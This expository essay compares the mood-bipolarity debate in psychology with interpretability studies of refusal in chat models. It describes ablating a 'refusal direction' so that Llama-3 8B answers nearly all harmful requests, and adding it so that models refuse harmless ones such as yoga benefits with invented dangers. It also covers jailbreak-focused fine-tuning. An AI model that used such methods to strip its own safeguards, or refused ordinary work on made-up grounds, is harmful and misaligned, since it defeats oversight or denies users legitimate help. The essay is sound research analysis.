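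Suppose, as a simplification, that how good a person feels is positivity minus negativity. Felt mood is then a single number on a bipolar scale, however the two systems behave. A person with 3 units of each feels neutral, and so does a person with none of either. *How Are You Feeling?* (2015) makes the related point that "so-so" on a two-sided mood scale can mean indifference or a mixture of good and bad.

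Research on affect gives a reason to expect something like this subtraction. In *The Affect System Has Parallel and Integrative Processing Components*, Cacioppo, Gardner and Berntson (1999) argue that the affect system works differently at different levels of the nervous system because each level has its own constraints. An animal at a water hole can register the water and a lion at the same time, but it can't approach and retreat at the same time. A bipolar output, such as approach or retreat, is therefore weak evidence about how many systems produce it. The same applies to a chat model, which in the end either helps or doesn't.

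However, the model is hard to refute because it fits both ordinary data that look bipolar and occasional mixed feelings. Under the model, joint activation is unpleasant, unstable and usually brief, so people would mostly feel one thing or the other.

### The bipolar side's replies

The yes-or-no format dealt with the complaint about loose use of the scale, at least in its original form. But the questions themselves might prompt the feelings, since a graduate who is asked whether she is sad may think of a reason to be. Larsen and colleagues reply that everyone has some reasons to be happy and some to be sad, so the questions should then produce mixed answers on ordinary days too, and they rarely do. This doesn't quite settle the matter, because a graduation gives people better reasons for both feelings than an ordinary day does.

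James Russell mainly replies that feeling good or bad is different from judging that something is good or bad. People can make many judgements at once, so a graduate may feel only happy while judging that it is sad to leave her friends. Larsen and his colleague Peter McGraw pointed to a study in which fans of horror films reported feeling happy and afraid at once during clips with nothing happy in them. The fans were therefore probably not just describing the film. Russell answered that they may have been glad to be watching their favourite kind of film, and that this too is a judgement.

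The remaining reply is that the two feelings alternate. Someone whose mood flips between happy and sad every few seconds would honestly say yes to both. Some of the older animal evidence for two systems shows this pattern. Rats given a mixture of sugar and bitter quinine rapidly alternate between the facial movements for liking and disgust. Hoemann et al. (2017) propose something similar for people, in which shifts of attention produce a chain of distinct but linked emotional events that people perceive as one mixed episode.

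Larsen's group tested whether people alternate between happiness and sadness by giving them two buttons, one to hold down while happy and the other while sad. Viewers spent more time holding both during bittersweet scenes. But people who switch often between the two feelings also have more chances to press the new button before releasing the old one. A later experiment reduced this problem by asking each viewer for a report only once, and viewers still spent more time holding both buttons during bittersweet scenes. However, another team found that people report more mixed feelings when asked about a longer period, as we would expect if the feelings alternate.

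Mixed feelings were also rarer in these experiments than in the questionnaires. In two of the button studies, most viewers never reported them for even a second during a clip nearly 20 minutes long. *Mixed Emotions* (2017) sampled people's inner experience at random moments and likewise found that when people had feelings, they usually had one at a time and occasionally several distinct ones at once.

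Moore and Martin (2022), in *Taking Stock and Moving Forward*, conclude that self-report alone cannot settle the dispute. That seems right, because every reply above depends on what people mean by their answers. Researchers who study language models can at least address alternation more directly, since they can project the same vector at the same token onto two directions.

### Are "happy" and "sad" opposites at all?

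Rafaeli and Revelle (2006), in *A premature consensus*, made a different argument against the bipolar view. They accepted that one-sided scales distort correlations, but denied that this explains why happiness and sadness correlate so weakly.

They first simulated 18 two-dimensional data sets, with 16, 36 or 72 questions, 200 to 3,200 respondents, and one-sided or two-sided scales. To mimic real questionnaire data, they then added random error, rounded the answers and piled up responses at the low end, more for some words than for others. Factor analysis recovered the two dimensions every time. This is reassuring, but because every data set had two dimensions, the simulations don't address the reverse error that Russell and Carroll had worried about, in which truncation makes one dimension look like two.

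For the real data, 3,896 psychology students at Northwestern University rated up to 72 mood words "at this moment" from 0 to 3. "Happy" and "sad" correlated at −0.23. Fifteen other words had a stronger negative correlation with "happy" than "sad" did. Thirteen still did under the polychoric correlation, which Watson and Tellegen had recommended for lopsided answers. In the two-factor map of the words, "happy" and "sad" were 120 degrees apart, whereas "active" and "inactive" were 186 degrees apart. The words closest to being opposite "happy" were "sleepy" and "drowsy".

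The comparison with "active" and "inactive" is the best part of this argument, because students rated all four words on the same scale. But the scale may not have affected all four ratings equally. Few students were sad when they filled in the questionnaire, so ratings of "sad" clustered near zero, while ratings of "happy" were spread fairly evenly.

The 120 degrees also has a possible explanation on the bipolar view. Perfect opposites on error-free one-sided scales correlate at −0.467, and the angle with that cosine is 118 degrees. This may be a coincidence. In a questionnaire that also covers arousal, the spurious dimension that truncation creates should end up mostly in a third factor, leaving the opposites about 180 degrees apart on the first two. (Rafaeli and Revelle's criterion for the number of factors did favour three when it allowed each word two large loadings.)

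Grouping similar words and correcting for random error gave a correlation of −0.36 between positive and negative feeling. This is far weaker than Yik's values of around −0.9, but close to the −0.40 that truncation alone produces when the average mood is one standard deviation happier than neutral. High and low tension, which nobody regards as independent, had a correlation of only −0.38. Researchers should first work out what correlation one dimension would produce, and since it could be about this size, these figures do little to show whether there are one or two dimensions.

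Rafaeli and Revelle ran two experiments that provide more direct evidence. They randomly assigned 164 students, and then another 160, to watch one of four nine-minute clips, and measured their mood immediately afterwards. These are the average scores in the first experiment, with 0 as the average over all four groups.

| Clip | Happy | Sad |
|---|---|---|
| Liberation of Nazi concentration camps | −0.64 | 1.22 |
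| *Halloween*, a horror film | −0.28 | −0.32 |
| Grazing animals | 0.16 | −0.33 |
| *Parenthood*, a comedy | 0.69 | −0.50 |

The horror clip lowered happiness compared with the clip of grazing animals, but it did not change sadness. Rafaeli and Revelle read this as evidence that the two can change separately. But a single axis from sad to happy gives the same result when each feeling is rated on a one-sided scale. A student who drops from very happy to slightly happy gets a lower happiness score, and her sadness score stays at zero.

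The second experiment came closer to contradicting a single axis. Compared with the animal clip, the horror clip lowered average sadness by 0.45 and average happiness by 0.18. If everyone moves the same way along one axis from sad to happy, the two averages can't both fall. But the drop in happiness is smaller than its standard error of roughly 0.21, so it could easily be chance. Horror also frightens people, and fear is unpleasant, so a viewer who is less happy and no sadder may still feel worse. The experiments therefore separate happiness from sadness more convincingly than they separate pleasant from unpleasant feeling.

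### Opposite states, opposite changes, opposite causes

Part of the trouble is that "opposite" has several meanings. *Static, dynamic, and causative bipolarity of affect* (Green et al., 1999) distinguishes three. Static bipolarity means that the true strengths of a person's pleasant and unpleasant feelings, free of measurement error, have a strong negative correlation. Dynamic bipolarity means that when one rises, the other falls. Causative bipolarity means that whatever raises one lowers the other.

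Static bipolarity can exist without the dynamic kind. Suppose people differ in a lasting outlook *u*, with a variance of 9, and their pleasant and unpleasant feelings also fluctuate from day to day, independently and with a variance of 1 each:

*P* = *u* + *e*  and  *N* = −*u* + *f*

On any one day, *P* and *N* correlate at −9/10 = −0.9. From one day to the next *u* cancels out, and the changes in *P* and *N* are uncorrelated.

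The reverse is possible too. Let *a* be how intensely a person feels things in general and *m* that day's mood, with equal variances:

*P* = *a* + *m*  and  *N* = *a* − *m*

The changes are now perfect opposites, but across people on a single day the correlation is zero.

Causative bipolarity is harder to establish by observation. Nearly all everyday events might raise one feeling and lower the other, which would make the two look opposite in both their levels and their changes. A drug could still act on pleasant feelings alone, but we would have to give someone the drug to find out.

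Even the dynamic kind may vary between people. Wilt, Funkhouser and Revelle (2011) followed up an earlier finding that the correlation over time ranged from negative in some people to positive in others. Their manuscript, *The Dynamic Relationships of Affective Synchrony to Perceptions of Situations*, says the earlier finding concerned positive and negative affect, whereas the published version refers to energetic and tense arousal. No account treats energy and tension as opposites, so people in whom they rise together don't contradict the bipolar view.

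The relationship between positive and negative feelings can also change within one person. Researchers tracked 101 first-year students around the release of their exam results and found that the two kinds of feeling became more strongly opposed as the release approached and less so afterwards.

### When two causes look like one factor

So far the danger has mostly been mistaking one dimension for two, but the opposite mistake is also possible. *On the dimensional indeterminacy of one-wave factor analysis under causal effects* (VanderWeele and Batty, 2020) explains that if two separate quantities influence each other over time, data from a single occasion may show only one factor.

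Suppose happiness and sadness are separate quantities, both measured from the population average, and that each suppresses the other:

next happiness = 0.7 × happiness − 0.3 × sadness

next sadness = 0.7 × sadness − 0.3 × happiness

A person who starts at (2, 1) moves to (1.1, 0.1), then to (0.74, −0.26), and eventually to (0.5, −0.5). At each step, the difference between the two values stays the same and their sum shrinks to 40% of its previous size. If happiness and sadness start out uncorrelated across people, with equal variances, their correlation is −0.72 after one step, −0.95 after two and −0.99 after three, at which point a psychologist measuring them will find one bipolar factor.

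Two separate states can look like one axis even if only one of them influences the other. If sadness never affected happiness but happiness kept lowering sadness, sadness would still come to mirror happiness. In the sequence account of refusal, the influence also runs one way, from harm recognition to refusal. Activations recorded after that influence has taken effect could look one-dimensional even though the model computed harm recognition and refusal separately.

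VanderWeele and Batty give the example of anxiety and depression. Factor analyses have suggested that questionnaires for the two measure a single general distress. But long-term studies have found that each condition makes the other more likely later, so two distinct conditions could produce the same factor analysis results.

VanderWeele and Batty's proof requires the outside shocks to each quantity to die away over time. They defend this assumption for traits that settle by middle age, but it describes momentary mood poorly. If new events keep affecting happiness and sadness separately and old moods fade, the correlation stops short of −1 and two factors can remain visible. Their general warning holds without the proof, because measurements from a single occasion can't show how much of a correlation comes from one quantity influencing the other. They add that finding more than one factor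 is evidence against a single dimension. This overstates what factor analysis can show, because truncated answers alone can create a second factor.

### Tests for harm recognition and refusal

The mood dispute suggests four tests that researchers can apply to chat models.

1. Look for combinations that one axis forbids. On a single axis, a model can't register request A as more harmful than request B and yet be closer to refusing B. Of the four cells, harmful-answered and harmless-refused are the places to look, provided that the cases outnumber what mislabelled prompts and noisy activations would produce. Larsen and colleagues had their calm-and-tense row for this purpose, and a refusal experiment needs something equivalent.

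2. Correct for error before interpreting a correlation or a cosine. A researcher can compute the harm direction twice, from separate halves of the prompts. If the two versions have a cosine of only 0.7, a cosine of 0.6 between harm and refusal directions estimated equally noisily from different prompts is close to the ceiling, and one axis remains a live possibility.

3. Vary the format. Scoring replies as "refused" or "answered" discards partial answers and warnings, much as a one-sided scale discards half of a mood. If the second dimension disappears under a graded score, or when the model has to answer in a different form, it probably came from the scoring.

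4. Intervene on each quantity and measure the other. Psychologists have tried films, gambles and imagined lottery wins, but one event can change several feelings at once, as a horror film does when it raises tension and lowers happiness. Steering is more precise, but a direction that mixes harm with refusal has the same defect as the film. The experiment also has to run both ways, to tell one axis from a sequence.

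## The 2024 experiment that found a single refusal direction

The one-axis picture of refusal dates from 2024 but grew out of a small experiment the year before. In *Refusal mechanisms*, Arditi and Obeso (2023) gave Llama-2-7b-chat, one of Meta's open chat models, instructions of the form "Tell me how to make a ...", ending in a dangerous object, such as a bomb, or an innocent one, such as a pie. They then copied some internal activations from a run on a dangerous object into a run on an innocent one. The model refused to explain how to make a pie, though its reply was still about pies. They concluded that the model computes a "harmfulness feature" separately from its representation of the task, and that later layers produce a refusal when this feature is active.

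In April 2024 a larger group including both of them posted *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a preview of the paper that Arditi and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference that year. As in 2023, they extracted a vector that they called the "refusal direction". They hypothesized that many different harmful requests activate the same intermediate feature, which puts the model into a "should refuse" mode. If so, removing the feature should stop refusals and adding it should cause them.

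### How the experiment worked

Arditi and colleagues studied thirteen open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. All are now old, and the group warned that its findings might not hold for larger or proprietary models. For each model, they subtracted the mean activation on 128 harmless instructions from the mean on 128 harmful ones, at every layer and every template token after the request. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, so it had 160 candidate directions.

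To choose among the candidates, the group used 32 further prompts of each kind. They picked the one whose removal most reduced refusal of the harmful prompts, provided that adding it made the model refuse the harmless prompts and removing it left the model's predictions on the harmless prompts nearly unchanged. As a quick measure of refusal, they used the probability that the reply would open with a typical first token of a refusal, which for the Llama and Gemma models was "I", as in "I cannot".

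Removing a vector chosen this way might merely stop the model from writing the word "I". The group excluded the last layers to guard against this, and also tested for it. With the vector removed, Llama-3 8B could still write "I cannot provide instructions on how to make a bomb" when a user asked for that exact sentence, so the vector affects more than the model's vocabulary.

### What removing and adding the direction did

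The first test used 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set. Removing the direction sharply reduced refusals across the model families and typically did little damage to general ability, as in Llama-3 8B.

| Measure | Unmodified | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 95% | 1% |
| Replies to them rated safe | 97% | 15% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 65.8 | 65.0 |
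| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 75.9 | 74.3 |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite false beliefs) | 51.7 | 48.3 |

The ability scores matter because a model that produces gibberish also stops refusing. Most changes in these scores were too small to distinguish from noise, with exceptions such as a 6.3-point fall for Qwen 7B on the mathematics problems.

On TruthfulQA, by contrast, scores fell in all thirteen models, by between 1.0 and 5.9 points. One question is why the government lies about the truth that UFOs are alien ships. The unmodified Llama-3 8B replied that there was no conclusive evidence that they are, while the modified model called it "the eternal question" and suggested motives for a cover-up. Neither reply is a refusal, so the direction seems to affect how readily the model accepts a doubtful premise as well as whether it refuses. Arditi and colleagues suggest that TruthfulQA's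 questions are similar to those that models refuse, which is plausible for the ones about conspiracy theories and stereotypes.

For the second test, they added the vector at a single layer while the models answered 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca, and the models began to refuse these too. The strength of the effect varied widely between models. On the validation prompts, the average log-odds that a response would open with a refusal were 7.7 for Llama-3 8B, or about 2,000 to 1, and 0.13 for Llama-3 70B, or slightly better than even. But the group had ranked candidate vectors by how well removing them suppressed refusal, so another vector might have induced refusal more strongly in the larger model. They did not measure general ability with the vector added, but a model that refuses ordinary requests would presumably do badly.

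### Harm, refusal or both?

Nearly all the prompts used to compute the vector were either harmful and refused or harmless and answered. The researchers then used the first-token measure to filter their validation and test prompts, dropping harmful prompts that a model would probably answer and harmless ones that it would probably refuse. This made harm and refusal overlap even more closely, and it removed the prompts that could best show which of the two a vector tracked.

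The experimenters did not treat the name "refusal direction" as settling what the direction represents, so the one-axis account goes further than they did. In 2023, Arditi and Obeso had used the same name for a mean difference between harmful and harmless prompts, taken from the outputs of a few attention heads, although they interpreted the signal as harmfulness. Andy Zou and colleagues also extracted a "harmfulness" direction from harmful and harmless instructions that year. Adding it raised refusal of harmless prompts by eight percentage points in one model, which is why the experimenters called induced refusal unsurprising in their April 2024 post. In the same post they took no position on what the directions represent, and in the paper they listed "harm" and "danger" as possibilities.

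The post makes a stronger claim when it treats a principal component analysis as strong evidence that refusal is one-dimensional. The group ran this analysis, which finds the line along which a set of points varies most, on activations from harmful and harmless prompts. The first component alone separated the two kinds of prompt, and the second did not. But if two compact clusters lie far apart, the line of greatest variation will run roughly from one centre to the other, however many concepts distinguish them. In the toy model with separate harm and refusal entries, clusters at (0, 0) and (4, 3) would give the same result.

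An experiment on base models, which have not yet had chat training, is more informative. The group took the refusal directions from four chat models and measured how closely activations in the corresponding base models aligned with them. The alignment was much stronger for harmful prompts than for harmless ones, almost as it was in the chat models. The group argued that, since base models do not refuse harmful requests, the representation must exist before safety training, which then connects it to refusal. If so, it originally tracked harm or something close to it.

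The premise that base models don't refuse no longer holds for all of them. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that the base version of Olmo-3-7B refused about 56% of unsafe prompts and 5.5% of safe ones when the researchers formatted them as a dialogue. A similar signal in that model could therefore already be partly about refusal. This doesn't show that the four older models would have refused, however, and the results from those models still favour the harm interpretation.

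### Why one direction can suffice without being the only one

Arditi and colleagues describe the direction as both necessary and sufficient for refusal. A hypothetical model might refuse if either of two quantities exceeds 3, one for harm and the other for questions it cannot answer. If harmful prompts sit at (5, 0) and ordinary ones at (0, 0), the difference in means is (5, 0). Adding it to an ordinary prompt causes a refusal, and removing it from a harmful prompt prevents one. An experimenter who used only these prompts would call the direction necessary and sufficient. But an unanswerable question at (0, 5) has no component along this direction, so the model would still refuse it after the direction was removed.

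The evidence that this direction is necessary for refusal therefore covers only the prompts tested. Later work found more than one direction that affects refusal. Joad and colleagues found them across eleven sets of refusals, and *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes cones of such directions.

A model that fits the sequence account would also pass both tests. Removing its separate refusal signal would stop refusals and adding it would cause them, while the model would recognise harm as before. The group proposed something close to this in April 2024, in which many harmful requests feed into one "should refuse" feature.

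Steering also leaves the vector itself underdetermined. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a short proof. For small changes, adding a vector *v* to the activations shifts the scores of the possible next tokens by roughly *Jv*, where *J* is a matrix. If *w* is a direction that the later layers ignore, then *Jw* = 0 and

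*J*(*v* + *w*) = *Jv* + *Jw* = *Jv*

The vectors *v* and *v* + *w* steer equally well, though they point in different directions. So a refusal vector could contain a large harm component that doesn't affect the reply, and steering would never reveal it.

Their experiments are less convincing than the algebra. They cover traits such as politeness and formality, not refusal. In the most striking case, two sentiment vectors with a cosine similarity of −0.54 produced nearly the same sentiment scores, but this would also happen if neither vector had much effect.

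*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) uses refusal to illustrate the difference between a way to control a behaviour and a variable the model uses. Counting the dimensions requires another kind of test. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) describes one for whether a model's answer is correct. The experimenters swapped activations between a correct and an incorrect example along different numbers of dimensions to see how many they needed to flip the prediction. The effect was largest with one to five dimensions. Arditi and colleagues did not run a comparable test for refusal.

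### The dangers of yoga

The best-known example from the paper is a request for three physical benefits of yoga. Gemma 7B normally listed them. With the vector added, it generated a refusal on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful", along with a warning that the poses can strain the body.

The vector may have raised the model's estimate of harm, which then led it to refuse. It may instead have produced the refusal directly, with the model adding a reason afterward. A language model writes one token at a time, and a justification is likely to follow "I am unable to provide information on the benefits of yoga".

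Other replies look more like excuses. Gemma 7B refused to list present continuous verbs, saying this would be illegal and unethical. In the 2023 experiment, Llama-2 declined to explain how to make a teddy bear "or any other living being". These replies don't show whether the models registered the requests as harmful, because a model that registered a list of verbs as dangerous would also have to give a made-up reason.

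Arditi described a follow-up in the comments on *Refusal mechanisms* that is better evidence. This time he left the activations unaltered. He gave Llama-2 a transcript in which it had refused to explain how to make a pie, followed by an objection that pies are harmless. The model apologised, said it could not give instructions for a pie high in calories, sugar or unhealthy fats, and then offered tips for a healthy one. An earlier refusal in the text was enough to produce a new excuse, but that refusal had already mentioned unhealthy eating, so the model could have taken its reason from there.

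The yoga reply is harder to interpret because the vector was active at every token, including those of the excuse. If the vector represented harm, it could have influenced how the model described yoga. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares directions from refusals for lack of knowledge with directions from safety refusals. It provides some evidence that the choice of direction affects the reason a model gives as well as how often it refuses. Even this effect could come from the opening words, since "I don't know" and "I can't help with that" tend to lead to different continuations.

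The reason a model gives for refusing is a poor measure of whether it judged the request harmful, because models differ in whether they give one. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models phrase refusals, found ethical reasons in 70% of refusals and no reason in 23%. Llama-3.1-8B gave no reason in 77% of its refusals. If the famous example had come from a model like that, it probably wouldn't have mentioned danger, whether or not the model had recognised harm.

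The excuse interpretation seems more likely, but the example can't establish it. A direct test would be to give an unsteered Gemma the first few words of the refusal and see whether it also calls yoga dangerous. Another would be to ask the steered model about harm in a separate question. Zhao and colleagues later ran the second test, and report that steering along the refusal direction tends to produce refusals without reversing the model's harm judgement.

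### Stock phrases as an answer scale

Arditi and colleagues scored the replies in their main tests by searching them for twelve stock phrases, including "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "I cannot". They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of these phrases anywhere, and as a non-refusal otherwise.

The paper's examples include both refusals and non-refusals that were miscounted. Qwen 72B said it could not help with an illegal break-in but then outlined one, and its reply was counted as a refusal. Llama-3 70B, asked for proof that the Earth is flat, explained that it is round, and its reply was counted as a non-refusal. That reply began "I'm happy to help!", and the paper's quick measure treated that first word as a sign of refusal.

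*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested a similar list of 31 phrases on 200 replies from 32 models. Human judges agreed with 93% of the refusals the list flagged, but it missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly indirect ones. Such a list probably works better on the models of 2024, whose refusals were formulaic. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) defends using phrase matching to measure over-refusal, citing a study in which it came close to human judgements, but notes that the method depends on template-like wording.

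Missed refusals cannot explain the ablation result. Arditi and colleagues also had a separate safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, rate each reply. The classifier rated only 15% of Llama-3 8B's replies safe after the researchers removed the direction, so at most about 15 of the 100 replies could be refusals in unfamiliar words.

This check is useless for the addition result, because a list of yoga's benefits and a refusal to give one are both safe. That leaves only the phrase count, which cannot distinguish a full refusal from a hedge. In one of the 2023 runs, Llama-2's response offered help with a pie, included a statement that it could not provide a recipe involving drugs or underage labour, and then suggested apple, pumpkin and cherry. The phrase count would classify that response as a refusal because it contains "I cannot".

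All-or-nothing scoring may also have made refusal look more binary than it is. In comments on the April 2024 post, Arditi said refusal seemed to be either on or off, unlike sentiment, which ranges from very bad to extremely good and which researchers can steer in either direction. That would make refusal a unipolar dimension, with no "harmless, comply" end opposite "harmful, refuse".

One result fits his view. Subtracting the vector from Llama-3 8B raised its prediction error on its own replies to harmless prompts from 0.195 to 0.441, whereas removing the component along the vector raised it only to 0.213. But subtraction moves a harmless request away from the harmful ones by the full distance that usually separates them, and predictions might also get worse that far out if the dimension were bipolar. The models also always chose the most probable next token, so a reply opens with "I" whether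 the odds in its favour are 1.1 to 1 or 2,000 to 1. Adding the vector in small steps, and scoring warnings and partial answers separately, would show whether refusal has only two states.

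## Different kinds of refusal, and answers between refusing and complying

A model may decline a request because it is dangerous, unclear, unanswerable or beyond what a text program can do. If each kind of refusal has its own direction, there is no single refusal direction to compare with the harm direction, and the result of any comparison will depend on which refusals the researcher collected.

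### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues took prompts from four public collections and sorted them into eleven sets. Six cover safety or policy issues, such as hate speech, help with crimes and professional advice that a chatbot isn't qualified to give. Two contain requests the model can't fulfill. "Unsupported" prompts need an ability it lacks, such as transcribing audio, and "humanizing" prompts treat it as a person with a body and a past. Two more contain prompts that are incomplete or have no determinate answer. The last set comes from XSTest, a collection that tests for over-refusal.

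For each set, they computed a difference in means from 32 of its prompts and 32 harmless ones. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, but the range was wide.

| Pair of directions | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Hate speech, help with crimes | 0.92 |
| Unsupported, indeterminate | 0.80 |
| General safety, hate speech | 0.70 |
| Help with crimes, unsupported | 0.48 |
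| General safety, humanizing | 0.23 |
| General safety, incomplete | 0.13 |

Sampling noise explains little of this. When the group recomputed a direction from fresh samples of the same kind of prompt, the versions had an average cosine similarity with each other of about 0.97 or more.

However, unrelated kinds of prompt would not give a cosine of zero here, because ten of the eleven sets share one pool of harmless prompts. For these sets, each direction runs from the average activation for the harmless pool to the average for the set. If the harmless average and the averages for two sets are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, so the angle between the two directions is 60 degrees and the cosine is 0.5. A typical value of 0.4 to 0.6 is therefore no evidence of a common refusal component. The 0.92 does suggest that two sets have something in common, and the 0.13 suggests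 that two others are unusually far apart.

The directions also reflect differences between the prompts themselves, regardless of how the model responds. Joad and colleagues checked that each set of prompts covers many subjects, so topic alone can't explain the differences between the directions. But an unfinished sentence differs from a request for help with a burglary in more than topic, and a model could represent that difference whether or not it refused either one.

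In a more direct test, described in an appendix to the paper, the group compared refused with answered prompts twice, once among harmful prompts and once among harmless ones. Each comparison holds the harm label fixed, so in the toy model with separate harm and refusal entries, both give the pure refusal direction and their cosine is 1. The cosine would also be 1 if harm and refusal were a single axis. The measured cosines were 0.28 and 0.24 in two versions of the test, and correcting for noise raises them only to about a third, so neither account fits. Models may refuse harmless requests for different reasons than harmful ones, such as an alarming word, or the harmful requests they answer may differ in kind from those they refuse.

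### One knob, many reasons

Steering made the eleven directions look much more alike. Joad and colleagues added each one while Gemma answered the prompts in their four-cell test set. At the highest strength, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the harmless ones. They concluded that the directions act as a single control that raises refusal and over-refusal together.

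Differences between directions are easier to see at lower strengths, because a model that refuses everything leaves nothing to compare. At a strength of 60 instead of 100, the crime direction made Gemma refuse every harmless prompt, while the incomplete-request direction made it refuse 47%. Even so, the trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones looks similar once we allow for strength. The humanizing direction at 60 produced refusal rates of 100% on harmful prompts and 66% on harmless ones, and the crime direction at 30 produced 98% and 66%. There were exceptions, such as Qwen-7B, where the incomplete-request direction left both rates near 50%, their intended starting point.

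That starting point is doubtful. The group chose the prompts so that an unsteered model would refuse half of each kind, but in one of their tables, unsteered Llama-3-8B refuses 44% of one kind and 26% of the other.

The steered models' reasons for refusing varied with the steering direction. Asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered along the humanizing direction replied that it was an AI and "not capable" of stealing. Steered along the incomplete-request direction, it replied that it couldn't understand the question. On 25 harmful prompts, Gemma's refusals always cited its own limitations under humanizing steering and harm or ethics under general-safety steering. The difference was weaker in Llama, where safety was the most common reason even under humanizing steering.

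Removing a direction derived from safety prompts gave a more mixed result. In Gemma, it ended all refusals in the hate-speech, crime and inappropriate-topic sets. Between 34% and 45% of refusals remained in the four sets unrelated to safety, so those refusals must also involve something else. But more than half of the refusals in these four sets disappeared, which suggests that the safety direction also contributes to a shared refusal process.

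The case for a common process would be stronger if one direction reliably removed all kinds of refusal. According to the main results, a direction averaged over all eleven sets removed 87% of refusals in Qwen, but according to the appendix, that figure came from a direction built from a single dataset. Five mixed directions, built the same way from different random samples of prompts, removed between 17% and 64%.

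### Shared features

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to examine these directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Each entry on the list is called a feature, and its strength is zero or positive. The autoencoders for Gemma had 16,384 features per layer.

For each of the eleven sets, the group ranked features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones, and kept the top 1,000. At layer 20, 893 features appeared on all eleven lists. The group describes these as a core shared by all kinds of refusal, alongside a tail of features specific to a style or subject.

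The core may be smaller than that. Most features in a sparse autoencoder are inactive on any given prompt. If fewer than 1,000 are more active on the refused prompts, the rest of each list consists of features whose activation doesn't differ, and these could be the same in every list. In the group's steering tests, about ten features per set worked best, and longer lists added noise.

Naming the features is also difficult. A language model labelled feature 7137 as requests for missing input when the examples came from all the sets. The label changed to "Malware and doxxing requests" when the examples came from the crime set, and to translating or transcribing attached media when they came from the unsupported set. The feature may have a general role in refusal, or the labels may just describe the examples.

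### Concept cones and independent directions

Another way to look for several directions is to start with the behaviour. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, the experimenters used an optimisation algorithm to find vectors that cause refusal when added and prevent it when removed, with little effect on other replies. They then looked for sets of perpendicular vectors *b*₁ to *b*ₙ for which every mixture

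*r* = λ₁*b*₁ + … + λₙ*b*ₙ, with each λ zero or positive,

has the same effects. They call the region that these mixtures fill a concept cone. With two vectors it is a quarter of a plane, and with three it is shaped like the corner of a room. They found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

A cone can exist even if refusal depends on only one number. Suppose a model refuses when the projection onto (0.71, 0.71) exceeds 3, and a harmful request sits at (3, 3), where the projection is about 4.2. Adding (1, 0) or (0, 1) raises the projection. Removing either one halves it to 2.1, so the model answers. Every direction between the two also works, so together they form a two-dimensional cone. In a five-dimensional version, removing one of the outermost vectors would take away only a fifth of the projection, so the edges of larger cones should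 work less well. In the experiments, the least effective directions did become weaker as the cones gained dimensions.

The basis vectors of a cone are perpendicular, but perpendicular directions can still affect each other in later layers. For example, if a request has activations *p* = 4 and *q* = 1 along two such directions, and a later layer adds max(*p* − 1, 0) to *q*, then *q* rises to 4. If *p* is removed before that layer, the layer adds nothing and *q* stays at 1. Removing *q* has no effect on *p*. This is a simple example of the sequence account, with *p* as harm and *q* as refusal.

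In Gemma 2 2B, the experimenters similarly found a refusal direction perpendicular to the usual difference-in-means direction. Removing either direction weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if removing either one throughout the network doesn't change the cosine between the activations and the other direction at any layer. Several directions nearly met this standard and still affected refusal, though each new one tended to have less effect than the last. Removing several together affected refusal more than removing one, which the researchers took as evidence of distinct mechanisms.

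But two separate inputs added to one total would also have a larger effect together. The experimenters acknowledge another limitation, that they optimised every direction towards the same target replies. They showed that refusal can be changed in several independent ways, but it is less clear that these correspond to different reasons for refusing. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) still describes the number of dimensions needed to steer refusal as unclear.

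### Factoring the effects of safety training

*The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, by Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), comes closest to a factor analysis of safety training. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised by role-play, fiction and other tricks. At each layer, they then fitted a matrix *W* to predict the activations after training from those before it. If training had changed nothing, *W* would be the identity matrix *I*, so *W* − *I* describes the change.

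Singular value decomposition breaks such a matrix into perpendicular directions and ranks them by the size of the change, σ. The effective rank is the number of directions needed to cover a chosen share of the total of σ². If the sizes are 3, 1 and 0.5, their squares are 9, 1 and 0.25. The first direction covers 88% of the total and the first two cover 98%, so the effective rank is 1 at an 80% threshold and 2 at a 95% threshold.

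With ordinary fine-tuning, the effective rank was 1 in the first ten layers and peaked around layer 20. The largest component predicted refusal well in later layers and responded mainly to harmful subjects. Smaller ones responded to words that set up a fiction, such as "imagine" and "hypothetical", or to mentions of ChatGPT. Another responded to instructions to start with "Sure, I'm happy to help". Removing that component impaired the model's refusal of one family of jailbreaks specifically, which is good evidence that the component had a particular function.

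The largest component doesn't separate harm from refusal, because the two coincided in the training examples.

In a mood questionnaire, a psychologist chooses the items, and each has a meaning before the analysis begins. Here the "items" are thousands of entries in the residual stream, which have no obvious meaning individually, and the researcher chooses the prompts instead. The researcher names each component afterwards, based on the words that activate it. The method also determines the axes by making them perpendicular and ranking them by size. This is convenient, but such axes need not match the quantities the model uses, just as a rotation in factor analysis need not match the causes of mood.

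The biggest difference is that this analysis covers only what training changed. As Pan and colleagues point out, an ability the model already had, such as recognising toxic content, may not appear in *W* − *I*. If the model could recognise harm before this training, harm recognition might therefore be missing from the components.

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) applies a related method to the activations themselves. Accounting for 80% of the variation took substantially more components for refused harmless prompts than for refused harmful ones. This may mean that one direction captures over-refusal poorly. But the components describe all the variation among the prompts, so the same result would appear if the harmless requests were simply more varied.

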